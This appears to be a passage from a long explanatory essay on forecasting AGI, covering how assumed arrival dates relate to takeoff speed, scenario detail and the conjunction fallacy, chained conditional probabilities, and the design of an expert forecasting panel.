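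Another commenter argued that fixing the difficulty isn't enough, because the result depends on what else the forecaster fixes. Suppose we start by putting AGI in year 10 for both kinds of takeoff. A gradual takeoff brings useful AI earlier, which speeds up research, so we move AGI in the gradual case up to year 5, ahead of the sudden case. Suppose we instead start by putting a half-capable AI in year 10 for both. A sudden takeoff gets from there to AGI almost immediately, while a gradual one takes until year 15. Help from useful AI might move that up to year 12.5, still later than in the sudden case. Both calculations assume the same difficulty for AGI and the same helpful effect of early AI.

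A further comment suggested a counterexample in which AGI arrives tomorrow through a sudden takeoff, earlier than any gradual takeoff could have produced it. The reply was that the two scenarios differ in difficulty, because in the sudden one people already know enough to build AGI. This answers the counterexample but makes the claim less informative, because "difficulty" now covers nearly everything that could make AGI arrive later. Another objection, which doesn't depend on definitions, is that useful AI can only bring AGI forward if more money and researchers would help. If AI companies already have as much of both as they can use, a gradual takeoff won't speed them up by attracting more.

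### How the averages can reverse

Gradual takeoff can bring AGI forward in every kind of world and still be associated with later AGI on average. Suppose AGI is either easy, needing 6 units of research progress, or hard, needing 16. Researchers make 1 unit of progress a year on their own and 2 units a year with help from useful AI.

In a sudden takeoff, AI gives no help before AGI, so AGI arrives in year 6 in easy worlds and year 16 in hard ones. In a gradual takeoff, useful AI appears in year 2 in easy worlds, after researchers have made 2 units of progress. The other 4 units take two more years, so AGI arrives in year 4. In hard worlds, useful AI appears in year 8, halfway through the work. The remaining 8 units take four more years, so AGI arrives in year 12.

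| | AGI is easy | AGI is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | Year 4 | Year 12 |
| Sudden takeoff | Year 6 | Year 16 |

Suppose that in easy worlds AGI arrives after 4 years if takeoff is gradual and 6 years if it is sudden, and that in hard worlds it arrives after 12 years if takeoff is gradual and 16 years if it is sudden. AGI then arrives earlier with gradual takeoff in both kinds of world. But if 80% of sudden takeoffs happen in easy worlds and 80% of gradual takeoffs happen in hard worlds, AGI arrives earlier on average with sudden takeoff: after 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8 years, compared with 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4 years with gradual takeoff.

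Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Someone who learns only that takeoff will be gradual should expect AGI 2.4 years later than someone who learns that it will be sudden, because a gradual takeoff suggests that AGI is hard. But making every sudden takeoff gradual, without making AGI any harder, would cut the average time to AGI in those worlds from 8 years to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 years.

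The reversal depends on how strongly difficulty and takeoff are correlated. If both 80% figures were 60%, sudden takeoffs would arrive after 10 years on average and gradual ones after 8.8, so gradual takeoff would also come first overall. With these dates, the averages reverse only if the share is more than two thirds.

A planner usually starts from the arrival date and wants to know whether the takeoff will be sudden or gradual. Suppose half of all takeoffs are sudden and, out of 100 worlds, 40 are easy and sudden, 10 are easy and gradual, 10 are hard and sudden, and 40 are hard and gradual.

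| Assumption | Worlds left | Share with sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by year 4 | 10 | 0% |
| AGI by year 6 | 50 | 80% |
| AGI by year 12 | 90 | 44% |
| None | 100 | 50% |

Assuming AGI by year 6 makes a sudden takeoff much more likely, but assuming AGI by year 4 rules it out, because arrival that early requires both an easy problem and help from useful AI. Real worlds don't fall into four distinct groups, so a real forecast wouldn't change this sharply. But whether assuming an early date makes a sudden takeoff more or less likely can still depend on how early the date is.

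### Filtering the runs of a model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, covers both the arrival date and the takeoff, so a forecaster can use it to see how the two are related. Each run uses a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The forecaster keeps only the runs that reach the first milestone by the assumed date and compares their takeoffs with those in all the runs.

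The AI Futures Project examined a quantity called b in the model runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. It measures whether AI's improvement of itself speeds up or slows down. Once AI has fully automated AI research, the model tracks how much faster research goes than it would with people alone. The value of b is the time this speed-up takes to double, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is less than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last.

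The calculation of b counts only improvements in *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. By design, it leaves out extra chips and better coding. It combines three estimates: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones, how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and how much research it takes to make software more efficient.

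Small differences in b have large effects. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months in total when b is 0.7, and 13 years when b is 1.2. The median b was about 1.2 in the AI Futures Model with Eli Lifland's settings, and about 0.7 in the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from April 2025.

Across all runs of the newer model, b was below 1 in 38% and below 0.7 in 17%. Among the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, b was below 0.7 in 35%. Assuming the early date therefore roughly doubled the probability of self-improvement at least as aggressive as in the earlier model's median case. By Bayes' rule, a run with b below 0.7 was about 2.6 times as likely as a run with a higher b to reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

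In 65% of the early runs, however, b was still above 0.7. Someone who reads "superhuman coder in 2027" and pictures the takeoff from *AI 2027* is picturing a minority of this model's early arrivals. The comparison isn't exact, because additional chips and better coding also speed up takeoff in the newer model, making it faster than b alone would suggest.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the link. First, the model is structured so that some settings make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder, which brings the date forward and speeds up what follows. Second, the forecasters specified a positive correlation between how quickly AI's coding ability and its research taste improve. That correlation may well be real, but the runs aren't evidence for it because the forecasters put it in. A forecaster could set it to zero and filter the runs again to see how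 much of the rise from 17% to 35% comes from this assumption.

Filtering also leaves fewer runs to estimate from. If 500 runs survive the filter, an estimate of 35% has a margin of sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. If only 50 survive, the margin is about 13 points. Running the model more times reduces this error but does not correct a mistaken assumption.

Forecasters also need to measure the length of takeoff within each run. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave a median of 2032 for an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Subtracting these medians gives a takeoff of three years, more than twice Lifland's median of about 1.25 years for the time between the two milestones. The gap arises because both the arrival date and the length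 of takeoff have a long tail of late or slow possibilities, and adding them pushes the later median further out.

Kokotajlo doubts the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, even though the model includes it. Kokotajlo suspects that takeoff should be extremely fast if AGI takes a long time, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then. The first methods to reach the threshold would also be inefficient, which leaves a lot of room to improve them on the same hardware. This is the overhang argument, made as a forecast about late arrivals in general.

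Filtering the runs can't settle the disagreement, because they all follow the same rules about how hardware and software combine. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better estimates of the model's inputs. The 35% is best read as the result of one reasonable set of assumptions.

### Revisions during 2026

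AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median arrival date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Small changes to Kokotajlo's settings also made takeoff slightly faster.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median slightly earlier again, to November 2027, and Lifland's to January 2030. Halstead's first forecast had a median of January 2029. But the update also forecast a somewhat slower takeoff and made very fast takeoffs less likely, because its new simulation of the leading company's training runs includes the time the company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

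The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Halstead thought this was too confident, lowered it to 60%, and reweighted the model's runs to match instead of discarding any. On those two figures alone, each run in which the coder arrives by January 2030 counts for 60/70, or 0.86, and each later run counts for 40/30, or 1.33. Reweighting preserves any link in the model between dates and takeoffs, so if early runs have faster takeoffs, pushing the dates back also slows the overall takeoff forecast. Filtering is the extreme case of reweighting, in which each run counts fully or not at all.

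Halstead then adjusted the length of takeoff directly, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes. The model ignores the possibility that AI will speed up chip production, so Halstead added a cap, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the runs, Halstead also made takeoff last at least six months, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks.

METR's November 2026 report, which found that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, changed the forecasts more than any of these revisions. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the report, AI in those runs usually had better research taste than they had assumed, about equal to a typical human researcher's by September 2026. Better research taste also makes takeoff faster in the model, so runs with a large speed-up today tend to have a faster takeoff too. Lifland and colleagues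 gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Others read the same report in a similar way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but expected that once one exists, AI that surpasses experts at everything will quickly follow. Redwood Research, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also took the news that AI is further along, and useful at a lower level of capability, as a reason to expect faster progress this year.

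Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. AI turned out to be closer to full automation than Davidson had thought and to be improving faster, which is enough to bring the expected date forward. Continued acceleration depends on a three-stage feedback loop, and the report has different implications for each stage.

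In the first stage, more capable AI does more research work. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he previously thought, because a moderate gain in capability recently produced a large gain in useful labour. In the second stage, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, even though experiments also need chips. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without causing a chip shortage, which rules out the most pessimistic views. Davidson always thought a later shortage was more plausible, and one could still occur, so the report changes his view of this stage little.

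In the third stage, research effort has to produce more capable AI. This stage also looks a little stronger, because some of the recent progress came from easier gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, rather than extra effort. How much stronger depends on what caused the recent speed-up, since anyone who attributes less of it to AI's own work has to attribute more of it to research having become easier.

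## Who builds it, by what methods and in what political setting

A date and a takeoff speed leave most of a scenario unspecified. A planner also has to make assumptions about which country and company build the AI, what methods they use, and how far governments and businesses have adapted by then. Forethought specified these details for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated.

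| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | Very likely the United States | Probably the United States, but quite possibly China | Either, with about equal chances |
| Builder | One of today's leading companies | One of today's leaders, a newer company or a government project | Left open |
| Methods | Probably today's | Today's with slower progress, or new ones after a slump | Left open |
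| Governments | No binding international agreement, no major US spending on AI safety research | Used to AI and better able to adopt it | Long used to AI |
| Economy | Little use of AI outside software | A decade's use of AI at least as good as early 2026's | AI deeply built in for some time |

Forethought writes "by" each date, but the descriptions only make sense for arrivals around those dates.

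One contributor to the note put the chance that the United States beats China at 95%, 80% and 50% for the three dates. Another estimated each country's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and for 2045 gave China 50% and the United States 35%, a wider gap than "about equal" suggests.

These figures can also be used to infer the date from the winner. If a forecaster thinks the three dates equally likely and accepts the first contributor's numbers, China wins in 25% of cases. Two thirds of those wins are in 2045, and one in fifteen is in 2027. Someone who plans for a Chinese victory on these numbers is therefore planning mostly for a late arrival, even if they haven't chosen a date.

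In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord drew a similar contrast for AI that was doubling the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. If such AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects roughly the same president, companies and technology as now. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next. Today's leading AI companies may have collapsed when a stock-market bubble burst. American export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips. Unemployment may be above 10%, and voters may be angry about AI. People who warned about AI's dangers may have lost their audience after many years without the upheaval they predicted.

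### Elapsed time, evidence and guesswork

The presidency changes with time alone. Americans will vote for a president twice more before 2035, and we can know that without a view about AI. China's chip industry also needs time, but it could still fail after 13 years of trying. The spread of AI through the economy depends on what AI can do in the meantime and whether people want to use it.

Elapsed time is a better guide to what won't have changed. Only about a year remains until the end of 2027, which is too short to build a new chip industry and probably too short for governments to negotiate and ratify a major treaty on AI.

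Forecasters have a different reason to associate an early arrival with today's methods. Suppose there is a 40% chance that today's methods can automate AI research. If they can, automation has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If a new approach is needed, the chance is 10%. Out of 100 futures, 20 have an early arrival with today's methods and 6 have one with a new approach, so today's methods account for 77% of early arrivals. An early arrival also makes it more likely that one of today's leading companies gets there first, since they are the best at using those methods. An arrival in 2045 would suggest that today's methods were not enough, which would reduce the leaders' advantage.

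Forcing the date, as in the earlier example of a crash programme, weakens only one of the two reasons. A forced arrival in 2028 would still happen under the current president, but it would be weaker evidence that today's methods were enough, because the programme might have paid for the discovery of new ones.

The burst bubble, the invasion of Taiwan and the unemployment rate are guesses. A later date gives each more time to come about, which is a reason to consider it more likely but not to assume it. Sometimes even the direction of change is unclear. For example, Forethought thinks a decade of widespread AI could improve public debate through tools that help people reason, or damage it through propaganda.

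### Assuming known methods

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that AI safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that developers build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. His argument assumes a method, not a date, though it is sometimes useful to people planning for an early arrival. Christiano gave prosaic AGI more than a 10% chance, and most of the reasons for studying it would still apply if it took fifty years.

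One reason was that researchers could start straight away, because they already knew roughly what such a system would look like. Not knowing the details would reduce their productivity only by a limited factor. Suppose safety work would have to be completely different for each possible design, and the most likely design has a 25% chance of being right. Researchers who work on that design have a 25% chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most four times as productive. Christiano also thought that AGI built on new ideas would probably still use many known techniques, so some of the work would carry over.

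Christiano guessed that an hour of safety research was perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, and thought prosaic AGI much more likely in that case. As in the example above, this infers known methods from early arrival, which requires two estimates. Christiano gave one of them, a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years if prosaic AGI is possible. The other is the chance of AI arriving that soon if it needs new ideas. The inference works only if this second chance is lower than the first. That is plausible because new ideas take time to find, but it is a separate assumption.

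The phrase "known methods" must be defined as carefully as "arrival". Ord argues that AI's core technology can change completely in nine years, citing the fact that nine years ago there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network behind them. By Christiano's standard, a better type of neural network doesn't necessarily involve a new idea about intelligence. Two people could therefore agree about everything that has happened since 2016 and still disagree about whether the methods of 2016 were enough.

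If AI arrives early, it will probably be built with known methods. That was purely bad news for safety in 2016, but by 2026 it had become partly reassuring. In 2016 Christiano expected prosaic AGI to learn by reinforcement learning to pursue something easy to measure, such as a company's profit, and he knew of no ready way to make it pursue what people want. Forethought now thinks the current approach might be unusually safe, because developers first train models on human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values. It still expects a greater risk of AI takeover if AI arrives early.

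### Nearcasting

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI strategy nearcasting*, proposed answering strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that the key events will happen in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", in which election forecasters estimate who would win if the vote were held today. Karnofsky was deciding which AI projects to fund, and found that many actions that would help under one theory of AI's future would do harm under another.

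His scenario concerns an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within about a year, mainly by training a model on many tasks and having people approve or disapprove of the results. Magma can delay for 6 to 24 months to make its AI safer without a competitor releasing something similar first. In the scenario, researchers still understand little of what happens inside AI models, and AI has many new commercial uses but hasn't yet transformed the economy.

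Karnofsky gave several reasons for working this way. Planners can start with a plan for a world like today's and then ask which expected changes would alter it. The assumption that the world will be similar is also most likely to hold if AI arrives soon, when people will have the least time to react and so benefit most from having thought things through. And planners who repeat the exercise every few years can see how their conclusions change and perhaps learn from it, which is harder with a single best guess about a world thirty years away.

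The last reason has had some time to take effect. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, described a complete reversal in AI safety work. He said it used to be mostly theorising and trying to persuade people to care, and now there is a lot of concrete work ready to start. A nearcast made today would begin from this changed situation.

Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight, and thought its conclusions would be far less trustworthy than those of good natural science. One reader objected to the name because nearcasts lack the record of success and regular feedback that nowcasts have.

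Karnofsky also acknowledged that the scenario implies a very sudden change, because the world still looks much like today's when transformative AI is only a year away. He thought the real change would probably be less abrupt, but found a sudden one easier to picture and a useful place to start.

An early date supports only some of what he assumed. It makes a familiar world more likely, because there is less time for change, and familiar methods more likely, because they must have worked. It gives no reason to think that Magma, the leading company, can safely wait 6 to 24 months. That depends on how close its competitors are and how cautious they are, so a planner can't use the date to decide whether Magma should delay.

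### Raising the chance of arrival by 2030

In 2022 Christiano wrote an essay about his agreements and disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is much more pessimistic. In the comments, Christiano put the chance of a "singularity", meaning something like an economy that doubles every year or two, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He asked whether an earlier date should change any of his disagreements with Yudkowsky.

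Daniel Kokotajlo replied that most would stay the same. But if Christiano gave arrival by 2030 a 50% chance, Kokotajlo thought he should also expect:

- a faster takeoff, more concentrated in one place
- less competent governments and societies, and less effective coordination and policy
- less progress on making AI safe and on understanding how it works inside
- fewer useful "warning shots", meaning accidents that alarm people in time to prevent something worse
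- a significantly higher chance of catastrophe

Raising the probability of an early arrival to 50% has a smaller effect than assuming that it will happen. Suppose Christiano thought a single AI project would dominate in 60% of the worlds with arrival by 2030 and 20% of the others. Raising the probability of arrival by 2030 from 15% to 50% would raise the overall chance of a dominant project from 26% to 40%. Assuming arrival by 2030 would raise it to 60%. This calculation keeps the 60% and 20% fixed, which is right only if whatever changed his mind about the date doesn't otherwise affect whether he expects one project to dominate. If he had learned that one company had made a secret breakthrough, the 60% should rise too.

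Slower progress on safety is the item on the list that follows most directly from the date. Kokotajlo pictured Christiano's typical 2035 as a world where the field has had 13 more years and has ten times as many brilliant researchers with at least five years' experience. An early arrival removes most of those years. How much that matters depends on when the useful work gets done. Another commenter, who also gave a singularity by 2030 at least even odds, expected most of the value of safety research to come very close to the singularity. If so, losing the earlier years would matter less.

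Fewer years also mean fewer warning shots if accidents happen at a steady rate. But accidents may be more frequent when progress is quick, because companies could give more people access to AI each year.

Governments would have less time to learn about AI, but their competence also depends on how they react to a shock. The same commenter thought the public and governments would "wake up hard" once AI began automating a lot of work. According to the 2023 essay on hardware overhang, coordination could even be easier early on because there are only a few companies to bring together.

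One project can dominate only if takeoff is fast compared with its head start. A company three months ahead could finish before its competitors begin if takeoff lasts two months, but not if it lasts two years. The technology's arrival date doesn't determine how large the leader's head start is.

The higher chance of catastrophe depends on most of the other items on Kokotajlo's list, so anyone who rejects some of them should raise their estimate of that chance by less. The list is a reasonable set of predictions about worlds where the technology arrives early, but only the lost years follow from the early date itself.

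Christiano may have moved in the direction Kokotajlo suggested. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported hearing from Christiano that he now gives a gradual takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40% chance. This report is second-hand, and something other than a nearer arrival date may have changed his mind.

### How detail makes a scenario less likely and more convincing

Each feature a writer adds to a scenario reduces the number of worlds that fit it. Take 100 worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2035. The first Forethought contributor estimates that the United States leads in 80 of them. The other numbers are invented for illustration. If one of today's leading companies is the builder in 60% of those 80, 48 are left. If AI investment slumped beforehand in half of those, 24 are left, and if unemployment has passed 10% in a third of those, 8 are left. A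 story with all four features would sound sensible, but it would have only an 8% chance of being right even if the date were correct.

Even professional analysts can judge a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would also be suspended that year. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

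The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, and details that look like causes are especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 58% chose it. When the age detail was about a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake. Writers who start from an assumed date are likely to make this mistake too, because they look for events that would explain the date. A reckless company that lets its AI improve itself makes arrival in 2027 easier to believe, and so does a sudden breakthrough, but a story that requires both is less likely than a story that requires only one.

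Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* recommends taking a story apart and asking how anyone knows each detail. In his example, a future war begins when China refuses to comply with an arms-control agreement, and he asks how the storyteller knows it will be China. Forethought does have reasons for naming China in its later scenarios, because China may come to make its own advanced chips and can expand industrial production quickly. Those reasons support a Chinese lead, but not other details a writer might add to the same story, such as a broken treaty.

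One commenter on the essay defended the forecasters in Istanbul. Those who read about Poland may have thought of a route to a break in relations that the others had missed, so their higher estimate could have been better informed. If so, the forecasters who hadn't read about Poland should have raised their estimate for a break from any cause. This is a good reason to write detailed scenarios, which can reveal routes nobody had considered. But this defense doesn't explain the heart-attack answers, where the same people saw both options together.

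The wording of the question also matters. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had also found that 65% of students made the mistake when asked for the percentage of men with each combination of traits, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100. Counting worlds out of 100 should also help scenario readers, though some will still make the mistake.

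Writers of detailed scenarios usually offer them as examples of the kind of thing that could happen, but readers often take them as exact predictions. Ord notes that many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, though it was meant as an illustration. Karnofsky advises relying on a scenario's broad themes rather than its details, much as we can predict that the world will warm over the coming decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

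Climate researchers' earlier emissions scenarios came with elaborate stories about how the world would develop, but hardly anyone used most of the detail. Climate modellers mainly needed plausible paths for emissions, and the field later moved to scenarios built around greenhouse-gas concentrations. Someone planning export controls on AI chips could likewise fix the arrival date and the state of China's chip industry, and leave open who is president, which company is ahead and how many people are out of work.

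## Asking forecasters for conditional probabilities, and multiplying them

Each detail added to a scenario multiplies its probability by a number below one. Forecasters can use the same multiplication to estimate how likely a technology is to arrive by a given date. They list the steps that have to succeed first, estimate the chance of each, and multiply those chances.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied conditional probabilities for ten steps and got 0.4%. They wrote it for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Their threshold was strict, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work for no more than people cost, which they took to mean less than $25 an hour, and to be in use on a large scale by 2043. An AI smarter than any person but too expensive to replace most workers would not count.

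| Step, by 2043 | Chance if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| An AI worker costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
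| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The step for running cost lowers the final probability more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain, and would improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years. That leaves a 1,000-fold gap, which AI could close only by needing far less computation than a brain. They thought this was possible, but that AI might also need far more.

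They admitted that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The probabilities of their ten steps have a geometric mean of 58%. For the product to reach 10%, that mean would have to be 79%.

The multiplication itself is sound. For three steps, the rule is:

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first and second)

Forecasters go wrong when they use how likely the second step looks today instead of how likely it would look if the first step had succeeded.

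### How one success changes the odds of the next

Suppose three steps must all succeed by a deadline. Each has an 80% chance of success in a fast-progress world and a 20% chance in a slow-progress one. The two kinds of world are equally likely, and the steps are independent within each kind. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%.

But the first step is four times as likely to succeed in a fast world as in a slow one. If it succeeds, the probability of a fast world rises from 50% to 80%, and the second step's chance of success becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%.

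| Step | Chance of a fast world, given earlier successes | Chance that the step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 80% | 68% |
| Third | 94% | 76% |

The product is 26%, more than twice the first answer. With ten such steps, the careless method gives 0.1% and the correct one 5.4%, about 55 times as much.

Forecasters can get the right answer more easily by multiplying the probabilities within each kind of world and then averaging the results, because they don't have to imagine what they would believe after two successes. All three steps succeed in 51.2% of fast worlds and 0.8% of slow ones, so the average is 26%.

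Conditioning can also lower a step's probability. Suppose a fourth step requires governments to let the technology go ahead, and they do so in 90% of slow worlds but only 50% of fast ones, because fast progress alarms them. Taken separately, that step has a 70% probability. If the first three steps succeed, the world is almost certainly a fast one, so the probability of the fourth falls to 51%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the careless method the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that someone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen, especially if they forget that there may be several ways past a stage. One commenter on the 2043 paper thought the label premature because Yudkowsky had based it on two examples. Businesses often estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates for each stage, and this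 works better than guessing the final figure. But businesses can measure these conditional rates directly, for example by counting how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. Forecasters have no such data on how often a world that invents the right algorithms goes on to build enough chips.

### Whether the 2043 estimates were already conditional

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this criticism. They said that their probabilities were conditional, and that some were very different from what they would have given for the step alone. They assumed that a world on track for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world does. In the online discussion of the paper, Sanders said that their estimate for chip production would have been much lower than 46% without that assumption. Conditioning also lowered their probabilities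 for some steps, such as avoiding war. A country that saw a rival invent AGI might expect to lose its export markets and military standing, and so be more willing to start a war.

This answers the simplest version of the criticism, but it doesn't show that they adjusted enough. For the depression step, they took a historical rate of one severe depression every 200 years and assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. A commenter objected that a severe depression seems much less likely in a world where AI already does a large share of the work. But removing that step would still leave the total at 0.4%.

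The war step, set at 70%, matters a little more. That estimate rested largely on the risk that China would invade Taiwan. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out that an earlier step already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, which would probably make the world less dependent on Taiwan's chips. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate might have relied too much on where factories are today. Raising it to 95% would bring the total to 0.5%.

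Ngo also thought that regulation should be less likely given that the earlier steps have succeeded, whereas the paper treats it as more likely. Both effects are plausible, and the direction of the adjustment depends on when the regulation would come. Heavy regulation in the 2020s would slow progress on algorithms and chips, so if those steps succeed, governments probably didn't impose it. But that success could then frighten governments into regulating in the 2030s.

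Even if nothing could derail progress, the first five steps multiply to 1.1%, so anyone who thinks the probability is much higher has to dispute those steps' estimates. Paul Christiano said he couldn't tell what event the 60% for algorithms referred to, because AI developers can often make up for weaker algorithms with more computing power. If so, algorithms, cost and chip production are not separate steps, since one very efficient algorithm would satisfy all three. The paper allowed for a wide range of computing needs, but it still required success at each step.

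Ngo's most damaging objection was that the paper lists events that could derail progress but none that could put it back on track, such as a huge government programme. He suggested estimating the chance of each. Sanders accepted that the paper gave no explicit probability to events that could restore progress, and that including them would produce much higher numbers.

### What has happened to the steps since 2023

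Some of the steps now look much more likely. Lifland and colleagues think that AI able to automate all white-collar work may well arrive before 2028. If it does, researchers will have the algorithms about 15 years before the deadline. Spending on data centres has also grown greatly. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $448 billion of capital investments in 2025. The imaginary "Manhattan Project for AI" that they asked economists about had a budget equal to about $120 billion that year.

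Governments have begun to intervene, as the paper expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. This didn't derail the company, which announced successors to both in November. Progress in office work is weaker evidence about cheap robots, which the paper's threshold also requires.

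Someone who now considers the first step certain could replace its 60% with 100%, which raises the total only to 0.7%. Then doing the same for the second step raises it to 1.7%. But the remaining estimates were conditional on success *by 2043*, which includes success in 2042. Success in 2027 would be much stronger evidence of fast progress and would leave 15 more years for the other steps, so those estimates should rise too.

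### A panel that predicts its own verdict

Forecasters can avoid long chains by fixing a single condition and asking what follows. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in the regular surveys described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). According to the announcement *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began in June 2025 and will run for three years. It has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also includes 60 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

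The experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. Forecasts differed little between professions but a lot between individuals. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month.

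The panel's scenarios for the end of 2030 describe slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional could in 2025.

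Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. They did not give the scenarios probabilities. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected its wording when critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability.

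Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expert should then predict that 24% of the panel will vote for rapid progress. Another expert, certain that progress will be moderate but expecting a quarter of the panel to exaggerate it, would predict 25%. Their answers are nearly the same, though their expectations about progress are very different. Some panellists also probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster later admitted doing.

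The institute asked in this way because it wants to score its panellists, and people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes. A better survey would ask for both the probability and the vote.

The same critics thought even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It includes the day-long freelance programming jobs mentioned earlier, songs as good as a record label's, and robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic put the chance of such abilities by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. A researcher at the institute replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The critic was too pessimistic about programming, at least. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

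The researcher also explained that panellists were choosing the closest match, so "slow" includes anything slower than the description and "rapid" anything faster. The scenarios therefore cover every outcome, but they are broad conditions for a forecast. "Given slow progress" includes a world where AI stalls completely as well as one where it does a day's programming unaided. Two forecasters can give different answers because they are thinking of different parts of that range.

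### Growth, jobs and catastrophe in each scenario

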